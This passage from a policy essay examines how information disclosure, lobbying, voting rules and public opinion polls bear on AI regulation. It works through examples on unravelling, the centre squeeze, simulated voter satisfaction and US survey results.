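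Suppose that developers have risk scores from 1 to 10, all equally common, and that each can prove its score and wants to look as safe as possible. If nobody published a score, a regulator would assume the average, 5.5, so developers with scores of 1 to 5 would publish to look safer. The remaining scores average 8, so developers with 6 and 7 publish too. The average among those still silent is then 9, so the developer with 8 publishes, followed by the one with 9. Only the developer with a 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, and the regulator can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

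Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, such as one between a regulated firm and its regulator. The regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any information the firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is to disclose everything. If lying were already illegal, a law requiring disclosure would therefore add nothing.

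The result depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI. Grossman assumed that information is easy to communicate and verify. As an exception, he described a doctor who could not explain a contribution to ulcer research to a patient without first giving the patient years of medical training. Many test results for AI models would be nearly as hard to explain to a legislator. In Milgrom's model, the regulator must also be able to detect that the firm is withholding something.

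That is difficult when the regulator does not know whether the firm has found anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a seller whose research is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether silence means bad results or inconclusive ones. Suppose a third of developers have tests showing that their model is safe, a third have tests showing that it is dangerous, and a third have inconclusive tests. If the first group publishes and the others stay silent, a regulator knows only that each silent developer has an even chance of having found a danger.

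A developer might also prefer not to test its system for problems. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who investigates in secret and can misreport the findings only within limits. A sufficiently sceptical receiver still learns everything the sender discovered. But even a regulator this sceptical can't learn the results of a test that the developer never ran, which is an argument for requiring developers to run tests as well as publish the results.

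Companies may also be unsure which news their audience will see as good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how unravelling can fail when the audience's preferences are uncertain. Proof that a model is very good at finding software flaws might persuade one official to buy it and another to restrict it. A developer that cannot tell which official will read its report has a reason to publish nothing, so its silence is not clear evidence that the model is dangerous.

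Some models of communication assume that people can withhold information but not lie, while others assume that they can lie without penalty. Most real statements fall between these cases. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models the middle ground, where people can lie but face a penalty for it. For example, a company that tells a legislature its AI model is safe may face an investigation if internal records later show otherwise. The legislature can reasonably believe more of what the company says when an investigation is more likely.

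### Help for lawmakers who already agree

Lobbyists can influence a law without misleading anyone or changing anyone's mind. Theories that treat lobbying as persuasion or vote-buying don't easily explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. The sums also look too small to buy votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite an estimate that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by $180.

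Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about many issues but have time to work on only a few, while a lobbyist specialises in one. The lobbyist therefore gives allies research, draft amendments and information about how colleagues are likely to vote. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because the legislator has to put in some work to use it. For example, an office that favours light AI rules might spend two of its ten spare staff hours a week on AI. If an AI company offers a nearly finished amendment, the legislator may raise that to five hours, taking the extra three from an issue such as rural hospitals.

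Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists rarely try to deceive legislators, because a group's aims are usually public and lying can ruin a lobbyist's career. But if half the legislature wants strict rules and half wants light ones, and only the second half receives such help from lobbyists, the law is likely to end up lighter even though no one has lied. Legislators can't prevent this by being sceptical of lobbyists' arguments.

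In the cheap-talk model, a lobbyist and an allied lawmaker want nearly the same outcome (b is close to zero), so the lobbyist can tell the lawmaker nearly everything and expect to be believed. Information therefore flows most easily within each camp, and an office can be very well informed about the arguments for its own position. The lobbyist and the lawmaker may still both want something far from what the lawmaker's constituents want.

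Groups without campaign money can also subsidise allied legislators, and Hall and Deardorff expect legislators to welcome them for their expertise. A small charity that understands AI testing could be a great help to an overworked office, though a large company can afford to help many more offices. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019) models both lobbies and policymakers as short of resources, and finds that policymakers sometimes induce lobbies to provide this help.

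Hall and Deardorff's theory may fit AI less well than farming. It predicts that lobbyists seldom approach uncommitted legislators, because lobbyists cannot be sure their help would serve their own cause. On a new subject like AI, many legislators have no settled position, and early advice could shape what they come to want. Hall and Deardorff present their theory as a complement to theories of persuasion, and explaining lobbying on AI may require both.

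### Disagreements that data cannot settle

The jury theorem assumes that one option is correct for everybody, but many political choices have no such option. Eubanks (2025), *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review in *Nature*, criticises a book by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders for treating democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into policy. She argues that this wrongly implies that disagreements would disappear if everyone had good data. People have interests that no common measure can compare, and they form their preferences partly by participating in politics, so not all preferences exist beforehand to be collected.

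Suppose everyone agreed that another year of testing would halve the risk of a serious accident with an AI model but delay a medical breakthrough by a year. A patient who needs the treatment and a healthy person who fears the accident could know the same facts and still vote differently, without either being mistaken. A jury theorem about the probability that the majority is "right" can't be used to decide which of them should win.

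Schneier's account is less naive than the criticism suggests. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, he describes democracy as an information system but says its first problem is misaligned incentives rather than missing data. He also warns that a more accurate way of collecting preferences might not be better, and says that keeping people engaged in governing themselves is good in itself. His account accepts much of Eubanks's point about participation, but leaves open how a system should decide between interests that really conflict.

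Models of information can include conflicting interests. In the cheap-talk model, the conflict of interest, b, stops the developer from telling the lawmaker everything. Such models can explain why better evidence fails to reach a decision-maker, but they don't determine whose interests should count for more once it does.

Facts still matter in disputes about values, because people often cannot tell whether they disagree about values or about facts. The patient and the healthy voter may each suspect the other of ignoring the evidence. If an independent test shows that the extra year of delay would barely reduce the risk, some supporters of the delay will change sides, and the rest will have to defend it on other grounds.

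## Models of voting rules: what each can promise

When voters still disagree after seeing the same evidence, an election has to decide, and the winner can depend as much on the voting rule as on what voters want. Theorists study this effect by holding voters' preferences fixed and changing only the rule.

| Rule | What a voter does | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Picks one candidate | The candidate with the most votes |
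| Ranked choice (instant runoff) | Ranks the candidates | The last-placed candidate drops out and those ballots go to their next choices, until someone has a majority of the ballots still counting |
| Approval | Votes for as many candidates as they like | The candidate with the most votes |
| Score (range) | Gives each candidate points, such as 0 to 5 | The candidate with the highest total |
| STAR (score then automatic runoff) | Gives each candidate 0 to 5 points | Of the two candidates with the highest totals, the one whom more voters scored above the other |
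| Condorcet | Ranks the candidates | The Condorcet winner, who would beat every other candidate one against one |

A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank strict (S), moderate (M) and light (L) regulation of AI in the orders S-M-L, M-L-S and L-S-M. Two thirds of voters prefer S to M, two thirds prefer M to L, and two thirds prefer L to S, so every option loses to another. Condorcet rules differ mainly in the procedure they use to break such cycles.

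All of these rules can fill a single office, such as a governorship. A legislature can instead use proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes. In an example from Ogren (2022), 60 percent of voters support the Republicans, 20 percent the Democrats and 20 percent the Greens. A five-member body would then have three Republicans, one Democrat and one Green. If the same mix of voters lived in each of five single-member districts, plurality voting would give the Republicans all five seats.

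### How a majority can lose

Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark are running for office. Adams and Baker want to regulate AI, and Clark doesn't. Of 100 voters, 40 vote for Clark, 35 for Adams and 25 for Baker. Clark wins under plurality, although the other 60 voters prefer both Adams and Baker to Clark.

Baker's supporters could prevent this by voting for Adams, but they would have to know that Baker is the weaker candidate. If both groups think their own candidate is ahead, neither will switch. Other rules reduce the need for this coordination. Under ranked choice, Baker is eliminated, and if Baker's 25 voters all ranked Adams second, Adams wins 60 to 40. Under approval voting, Adams overtakes Clark once six of Baker's supporters also vote for Adams. In a five-seat district with proportional representation, Clark's party would win two seats, Adams's two and Baker's one, so supporters of regulation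 would have a majority without having to agree on a candidate.

### The centre squeeze

Ranked choice works well in that election because the similar candidates are on the same side. It can fail when a compromise candidate stands between two rivals. Suppose three candidates propose strict, moderate and light regulation of AI, and 100 voters rank them as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
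|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | S | M | L |
| 13 | M | S | L |
| 11 | M | L | S |
| 37 | L | M | S |

M would beat S by 61 votes to 39 and L by 63 to 37, so M is the Condorcet winner. But only 24 voters put M first. Under plurality, S wins with 39 votes. Under ranked choice, M is eliminated first, 13 of M's ballots go to S and 11 to L, and S beats L by 52 to 48. Voting theorists call this a centre squeeze. The candidate in the middle loses first choices to both sides and is eliminated before most voters' second choices count.

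Because L's supporters ranked the candidates honestly, they got their last choice, S. If seven of them had put M first, L would have dropped out with 30 votes to M's 31, and M would have beaten S by 61 to 39.

Under approval voting, M wins easily if everyone votes for their top two candidates, with 100 votes to 52 for S and 48 for L. If M's 24 supporters vote only for M, M can still win if just 16 of the other 76 voters vote for M as well as their favourite, as long as none of the 76 votes for anyone else. But if everyone votes only for their favourite, the totals are the same as under plurality, and S wins.

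S's supporters have a good reason to vote only for S, since a vote for M could make S lose. L's supporters don't have this reason if they know that L can't win. If all 37 also vote for M, M has at least 61 votes, more than S can reach. But a misleading poll that put L in the lead could persuade L's supporters to vote for L alone. Under approval voting, M's victory may therefore depend on voters having accurate information about one another.

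Approval voting can produce a worse result than plurality. The Sightline Institute, an American think tank, warns that it can elect the Condorcet loser, the candidate who would lose to each of the others head-to-head. In this example, L is the Condorcet loser, but if the 11 voters who rank M first and L second vote for both, while everyone else votes only for their favourite, L wins with 48 votes to 39 for S and 24 for M.

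The result under score voting depends on how much voters like their second choice. Suppose every voter gives 5 points to their favourite and 0 to their last choice. If they all give their second choice 2 points, M wins with 272 points to 221 for S. If they give it only 1 point, S wins with 208, and M and L get 196 each.

If those scores measure real satisfaction, electing S in the second case gives voters the most total satisfaction, even though 61 of them prefer M. Supporters of Condorcet rules and supporters of score voting can therefore disagree about who ought to win, and better vote counting would not resolve that disagreement.

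### Two theorems about what no rule can do

Arrow's theorem, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, is about procedures that turn voters' rankings of the options into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes five conditions that such a procedure might be expected to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
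- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and finitely many voters, but at least two. Plurality, for example, violates the last condition. Clark beats Adams 40 to 35 when Baker runs but loses 40 to 60 when Baker doesn't, even though no voter has changed their mind about the two.

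The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, where majority rule meets every condition. It also allows a good procedure when voters' preferences follow a simple pattern. In the centre-squeeze example, nobody ranks M last, because M lies between S and L. One-against-one majorities then give a clear ranking of M, S, L. The theorem does not cover score voting, because voters provide more than rankings, but score voting doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Voters who always give 5 to the best candidate running and 0 to the worst may change their other scores when someone new enters.

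The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns strategic voting under rules that choose a single winner from voters' rankings without chance. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three candidates could each win under some set of ballots, then either one voter is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the candidates who could win, or in some situation a voter does better by submitting a false ranking. In the centre-squeeze election, for example, if six of L's supporters have already put M first, a seventh can change the winner from S to M by doing the same.

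The philosopher Allan Gibbard also proved a broader result that covers approval and score voting. If a rule doesn't involve chance, has no dictator and allows at least three possible winners, a voter could have preferences for which the best ballot depends on how others vote. That voter has to guess what the others will do.

Rules that use chance can avoid this. For example, officials could draw one ballot at random and elect its top candidate, so nobody would have a reason to lie. But in the simulations in *Range voting* (Smith, 2000), this lottery chose much worse candidates than plurality did.

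Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, describe a more specific trade-off between two assurances voters would like. The first is that giving their favourite full support won't get them a worse result, and the second is that supporting a second candidate won't hurt their favourite. Approval voting offers the first and ranked choice voting offers the second. Wolk and colleagues know of no non-random voting rule that offers both when more than two candidates run.

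Neither theorem establishes how often these problems arise or how much harm they do. A rule that fails in one election in a thousand would be much better than one that fails in one in ten.

### Simulated elections

Researchers try to measure the harm by simulating elections. A computer creates voters and candidates and assigns a number to how satisfied each voter would be with each candidate. The researcher can then see which candidate would have satisfied voters most in total. The satisfaction lost by electing someone else, averaged over many elections, is a rule's Bayesian regret. Voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) expresses the same thing as a percentage:

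VSE = 1 − (regret of the rule ÷ regret of picking a winner at random).

A rule that always elected the most satisfying candidate would score 100 percent, and picking at random scores 0.

Smith tested 30 voting systems, counting honest and strategic versions separately, under 144 combinations of assumptions. The elections had 5 to 200 voters and two to five candidates. Voters' satisfaction was random in some elections and depended in others on how well the candidates' positions matched their own. Score voting had the lowest regret in all 144 combinations, both among honest voters and among strategic ones.

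The table below gives Smith's results from *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals*, averaged over 2.2 million elections with 50 voters, five candidates and two issues. The last column gives VSE figures by the statistician Jameson Quinn for the Center for Election Science, an American group that campaigns for approval voting. Quinn's ranges cover different levels of strategic voting.

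| Rule | Regret, honest voters | Regret, strategic voters | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.23 | 84–96% |
| Approval | 0.17 | 0.23 | 89–95% |
| STAR | not tested | not tested | 91–98% |
| Condorcet | 0.15 | 0.59 | 86–98% |
| Ranked choice | 0.24 | 0.61 | 79–92% |
| Plurality | 0.38 | 0.61 | about 75% |
| Random winner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Smith's figures for strategic voters depend heavily on the assumption that polls name two frontrunners at random and voters believe them. Under plurality, everyone then votes for whichever frontrunner they prefer, so the other three candidates have no chance. The result is about as bad as a majority vote between two randomly chosen candidates. Ranked choice does equally badly because voters put one frontrunner first and the other last. Approval voters can support an outsider as well as a frontrunner, so a good outsider can still win. Voters usually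 see some merit in real frontrunners, which would improve plurality's results.

Reformers often repeat a claim that relies on the same assumption. According to *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, score voting "effectively doubles the benefit brought about by the invention of democracy". With strategic voters, moving from a random winner to plurality lowers regret by 0.39, and moving on to score voting lowers it by another 0.38. With honest voters, the two gains are 0.63 and 0.33, so the second is only about half the first. The first gain also doesn't measure what democracy has achieved, because countries without elections don't pick their rulers at random.

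Quinn's simulated voters form clusters with similar views on related issues, which is probably more realistic. According to the Center for Election Science, almost half of the model's elections were easy, meaning that the plurality winner also beat every other candidate one-on-one, and about 9 percent had a centre squeeze. The low end of the range for ranked choice is less realistic, because it assumes that every voter is strategic. In *Simplified VSE graph*, Quinn (2017) acknowledged that "normal humans would never think of" the strategy he simulated for that rule.

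Wolk and colleagues later simulated 10,000 elections with six candidates each, and a Condorcet rule and STAR performed best. Wolk heads the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR. However, Quinn's early work came before serious campaigning for STAR, and Quinn had expected the results to favour a different family of rules.

They also measured how much a voter whose ballot decides the result gains by voting strategically. On their scale, 100 percent would mean a guaranteed switch from an average candidate to the voter's favourite. Abandoning a favourite for a stronger candidate gained 14 percent under plurality and 3 percent under ranked choice. The best strategy gained 10 percent under approval voting and 2 percent under STAR. None of the strategies they tried produced a gain under the Condorcet rule.

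Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, estimated how often honest voting is stable, meaning no group of voters could get a result they all prefer by voting differently. Ranked choice was the least vulnerable to strategy, and approval and score voting were among the most vulnerable. Approval voting can still have good VSE results, because strategic voters mostly adjust how many acceptable candidates they support, and the winner may still be someone most people like.

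*A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, a separate simulation without strategic voters, found Condorcet rules well ahead, with plurality and ranked choice lower on every measure. The case against plurality is fairly robust, since it comes last or close to last in all the simulations of voter satisfaction. The ranking of the other rules is much less certain because it changes with the assumptions about strategic voting.

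Simulated voters are also better informed than real ones. *A Satisficing Voter Model* points out that standard VSE simulations assume that all voters know their own preferences and complete the whole ballot. A real voter may know that a candidate is a Democrat but not what the candidate thinks about testing AI models. The Center for Election Science also notes that VSE doesn't account for how a new rule would change who runs and how they campaign. Those effects could matter more than how votes are counted.

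### The argument from catastrophic risk

Some members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, argue that better voting rules would make global catastrophes less likely. Blend (2025), in *Fixing The Bottleneck Behind Every EA Cause*, calls approval voting a "meta-level intervention" that would help with almost everything the movement cares about, including AI governance. The post comes from the Center for Election Science and asks for donations. Put together with Ogren's more detailed essay, the argument has five links:

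1. Donors pay for campaigns that change the voting rule, first in cities, then in states and eventually for national elections.
2. Voters elect candidates with broader support, or more parties win seats.
3. Politicians have more reason to cooperate, and fewer terrible leaders take office.
4. The government passes better long-term policy on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI.
5. Those policies make a catastrophe less likely.

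If each link had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chain would hold about 3 percent of the time. That might still justify the money if the catastrophe were bad enough, but the case would then depend heavily on how good the estimates are. Elections in places that have changed their rules provide some evidence on the first three links. The simulations bear only on the second, and suggest that most alternatives to plurality would elect candidates voters like better.

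Ogren, who researches voting methods, estimated that using approval voting for every American election would be worth about $45 billion over 30 years through better leaders, and called this "very disappointing" given the cost of campaigning for it. Ogren valued electing the House of Representatives by proportional representation at roughly $13 trillion, because Ogren expects it to end the two-party system and reduce polarisation.

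The larger figure starts from an estimate that the risk of a second American civil war costs $370 billion a year. Ogren assumed that this was a fifth of the total harm from polarisation, that proportional representation would halve the harm, and that the benefit should be halved again because the Senate would stay as it is. Ogren says the first halving rests on informal reasoning and calls it the most pivotal uncertainty. The one-fifth share is also a guess. If the larger figure is even roughly right, nearly all the benefit comes from reducing polarisation in national politics, so approval voting in a few cities is valuable mainly as a step towards larger reforms.

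Even the effect on polarisation is disputed. A politician who had worked in the European Parliament replied to Ogren that parties there still form left and right blocs, that bargaining moves into private chats within a bloc, and that small fringe parties can demand large concessions for their support. Ogren answered that districts with fewer than ten seats would limit the number of parties, and added that the danger in the United States comes more from hatred between two large parties than from a few extremists.

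Ogren was mostly pessimistic about whether a better voting rule would reduce catastrophic risk, because voters choose politicians for their competence only to a limited extent. Such a rule might help most by keeping out exceptionally bad leaders, who can win when their opponents split the vote or when the only other serious candidate looks even worse.

The fourth link is especially weak for AI while few voters treat AI as a priority, because a better voting rule will then elect someone whom voters prefer on other issues, whatever that person thinks about AI. A better rule might still make AI more visible as an issue. Under plurality, a candidate who runs mainly on AI safety takes votes from the most similar major candidate. Under approval voting, people can support both, and the major parties can see from the count how many voters supported the AI safety candidate.

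### Invented numbers and missing voters

Blend's post drew several objections, including one to a page that a supporter had cited, *Estimating lives Range Voting would save*. The page assumes that score voting in the United States would cut the risk of a crash killing 2 billion people within 50 years by 5 percentage points, and multiplies that reduction by 2 billion to get 100 million lives saved. In the discussion of *Fixing The Bottleneck Behind Every EA Cause*, a commenter called Larks wrote that such numbers "just seem totally made up".

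The supporter, Clay Shentrup, replied that the page cites Bayesian regret and several independent ways of reaching a similar figure. His reply doesn't justify the estimate. Regret measures how well the winner matches voters' preferences, and no simulation connects that to a number of deaths. One of the other methods compares life expectancy in democracies and non-democracies, such as Taiwan and China, which differ in many ways besides their elections. It then assumes that score voting would bring a similar improvement, based on the claim that score voting doubles the benefit of democracy.

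Larks also pointed out that voters may not want the policies that effective altruists want. Britain's commitment to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid was never popular, and Larks suspected that it lasted as long as it did only because the government was not fully accountable to voters. A better voting rule might have ended it sooner. Blend replied that a divided government often can't act even when voters agree. That is a good answer for policies with broad public support, which may include safety tests for AI models, but not for precautions that most voters oppose.

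Ogren's estimate partly allows for this by dividing the benefit of more satisfying leaders by 50, on the grounds that most of what voters value in a politician does little good from a nonpartisan, humanitarian point of view. Ogren warns that this number could be wrong by well over a factor of ten.

A deeper problem is that many of the people affected by a policy have no vote. Suppose an AI safety rule would cost each of 100 million voters $50 and spare each $40 of expected harm. Together they would lose $1 billion. If the rule would also spare 2 billion foreigners $40 each, the world as a whole would gain $79 billion. If voters cared only about themselves and this one issue, a voting method with a perfect VSE would still elect the candidate who opposes the rule. Future generations can't vote either, and 80,000 Hours' *Voting reform* describes their lack of representation as perhaps a more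 serious issue than the obstacles to changing the voting rule.

Shentrup answered that human welfare is the sum of individuals' self-interested utilities, so voters' preferences can't conflict with it. But the sum in a simulated election includes only voters, so this answer leaves out the people Larks was asking about. Shentrup conceded that voters often don't know which policies would serve their own interests, and proposed election by jury as a remedy.

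The objection is weaker for disasters that would also hurt the voters. Someone who cares nothing for foreigners or future people still has a reason to want protection from an AI accident in their lifetime. Voters who act on that reason will also protect others, but only until further precautions would burden the voters more than benefit them.

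## Surveys: what the public wants and what officials think it wants

An AI accident could hurt voters, and most survey respondents want the government to guard against one. It is harder to find out what they would give up for that protection and whether their representatives know they want it.

### Choosing between imaginary rules

If a pollster asks people whether they want safety, innovation and international cooperation, most will say yes to all three. In a conjoint experiment, respondents have to choose between two invented proposals, shown side by side, whose features a computer has picked at random.

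Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their proposals for regulating AI differed in three ways:

- **Purpose:** to protect people from AI harms, or to promote innovation.
- **Author:** governments, or technology firms.
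- **Level:** national, or international.

One pair might set a national safety rule written by technology firms against an international innovation rule written by governments. A single choice doesn't show which feature decided it. But each person judged nine pairs, about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, for about 128,000 choices in all. The other features balance out over that many choices, so if people choose safety rules more often, safety must be the reason.

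Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57 percent, respondents therefore chose safety over innovation about 60 percent of the time (solving 0.57 × (2p − 1) = 0.12 for the share p), a clear but not overwhelming preference. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

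Some respondents answered carelessly. About 39 percent failed an attention check, and people picked whichever proposal came first 56 percent of the time. Because the computer assigned features at random, carelessness can't create a preference for safety. It probably makes the preference look weaker than it is, since the results were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. The preference for government authority is less certain. It was 4 points stronger in the second topic a respondent saw than in the first, a difference larger than the preference's average size, so some people may have been forming their opinions during the survey.

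The preferences also varied by country.

| Country | Purpose | Author | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
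| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

People who thought AI risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made little difference. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an elite, defined as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of these. The elite's margin for safety was 8.5 points smaller, and its margin for government over firms was 8.6 points larger. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

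Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They estimate that the most popular combination is an international safety rule written by governments, which they liken to the European Union's AI Act. The least popular is a national innovation rule written by firms, which they liken to current American policy.

For the United States, the claim holds for purpose and authorship but not for level, on which Americans had no clear preference. The claim also reduces each country's policy to three labels, although many American states write their own AI laws. Preferring "safety" to "innovation" is also different from endorsing the AI Act, which respondents may never have heard of. The experiment is better evidence of which direction people want policy to move than of whether a majority supports any particular law.

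### American polls on AI rules

Simpler questions produce larger majorities. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80 percent of registered voters wanted regulation to prioritize protecting the public, while 19 percent wanted it to prioritize innovation. The same voters split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate with other countries, which is consistent with the American result in the conjoint experiment.

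Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63 percent thought so and 2 percent thought it was moving too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll that autumn, described in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 percent chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow". In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said it had done too much.

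Most supporters of both parties share this view. In October 2026, Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent of people trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Yet in the Fox News poll, slightly more voters gave a great deal of responsibility for the issue to the technology industry (54 percent) than to the federal government (51 percent). Voters may think that companies should fix the problem but not trust them to do it.

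### Where AI ranks among other issues

A legislator deciding whether to defy the public on AI needs to know how many people would change their vote over it. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published a month before the November elections, 44 percent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just below gun policy and far below the economy, which 84 percent called very important.

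Even 44 percent overstates how much AI matters to voters, because respondents could call any number of issues very important. Adding up the figures for all 16 issues shows that the average voter did so for about eight. A legislator who agrees with a voter on the other seven is unlikely to lose that voter's support over AI.

AI held a similar rank three years earlier. Axios' *Poll* (2023) placed regulating AI 11th of 15 priorities, with 27 percent of adults calling it a top priority. The two questions differ too much to show whether concern about AI rose over those years. If it did, concern about other issues seems to have risen about as much.

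Another poll from autumn 2026 appears to contradict this. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI. But an election covers many issues at once, so a voter can truthfully give that answer and still vote for the candidate's opponent.

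The electoral reward for supporting AI rules also differs by party. According to Pew Research Center, AI was very important to 54 percent of people backing Democratic candidates for Congress and 34 percent of those backing Republicans. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, produce a stronger reaction in both groups. Among all voters, 61 percent disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8 percent liked such leaders. Among Republican voters, the figures were 44 and 14 percent. People can see and hear a data centre, and they know which officials approved it. Politicians may therefore feel pressure over data centres well before they feel any over AI safety tests.

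### How much the wording matters

In November 2025, Congress was considering a federal law that would block, or preempt, state AI laws. Two groups with opposite positions on preemption published polls that month, and each found that the public agreed with it.

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by a technology industry group, asked voters to choose between "a single national development policy" on AI and 50 states mandating their own. Voters chose the national policy by 71 percent to 29. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* asked whether Congress should use a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI. Voters opposed this by 57 percent to 19, with the rest unsure.

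These results are compatible. TechNet did not let people choose both national and state rules, or say that they didn't know. When Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* offered both, 73 percent wanted the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Many voters apparently want both a national standard and freedom for their state to act. Neither November poll could identify these voters, and either side could count them as supporters.

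TechNet then presented a series of statements, almost all in favour of a single national standard, such as the claim that fragmented state rules would weaken America against foreign competitors. When TechNet repeated its original question, support had risen only from 71 to 75 percent, so the limited choice of answers probably influenced the result more than the one-sided arguments did. Respondents also agreed that state and local authorities should not set "national security standards" for AI, but the poll's summary changed this to "security standards", a much broader claim.

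Groups that favour regulation also use wording that helps their case. In the Common Sense Media survey, 81 percent agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines" for a decade. Only 59 percent opposed the provision in Congress that would have done so. Citing the first figure as opposition to the provision would overstate that opposition by 22 points.

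Support also depends on how strict the proposed rules are. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Gallup finding that 97 percent of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, in the Cobb County Courier, reports that 58 percent agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Earlier polls show a similar drop. In November 2022, 82 percent of Americans supported government regulation of AI, but in another pollster's survey two months later, only 55 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate it much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

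Sponsorship by an advocacy group does not always inflate support. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for oversight of advanced AI, and its *New Polling* (2026) found that 81 percent of voters in competitive Senate states preferred guardrails and 6 percent preferred no regulation. The share in favour is almost the same as in the Fox News poll. The low opposition is less informative, because few people would defend having no rules at all. The institute's later poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), also asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful systems. Standards won by 66 percent to 21, so about a fifth of voters wanted something stricter.

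In at least one direct test, the wording of the question hardly affected the results. In April 2023, YouGov asked three groups of Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 percent when the question included no arguments, 61 percent with an argument in favour and 60 percent with arguments on both sides.

People may also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven compared two seemingly conflicting polls from 2025. When Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", Americans split almost evenly on whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Pew found that far more people were concerned about AI than excited about it. After interviewing 500 adults, Second Raven concluded that respondents had been judging different technologies. If one person is thinking of a photo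 app and another of a system that could design a virus, they may give different answers about "AI" even if they agree about both technologies.

### Support when rules have a cost

Most Americans support AI rules even when pollsters mention a drawback. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority still preferred stricter regulation when the question mentioned that America might lose its lead to China.

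For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, after experts from both sides had checked them. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79 percent wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, to pass a government test before use. Support for testing these programs may not carry over to frontier models, which are behind most fears of catastrophe.

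In all of these questions, the burden falls on the country or the industry. No respondent had to say whether they would pay $10 more a month for a chatbot or wait another year for a better one. Support could fall considerably if people expected to bear the burden personally.

A 2026 follow-up, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, found that 80 percent of adults nationally supported a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, as did majorities of both parties in all 39 competitive states and districts surveyed. The researchers had chosen only policies that earlier surveys had shown to be popular with both parties. The results are therefore good evidence that these policies have wide support, but they can't show how often Democrats and Republicans agree about AI in general.

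### What politicians think their voters want

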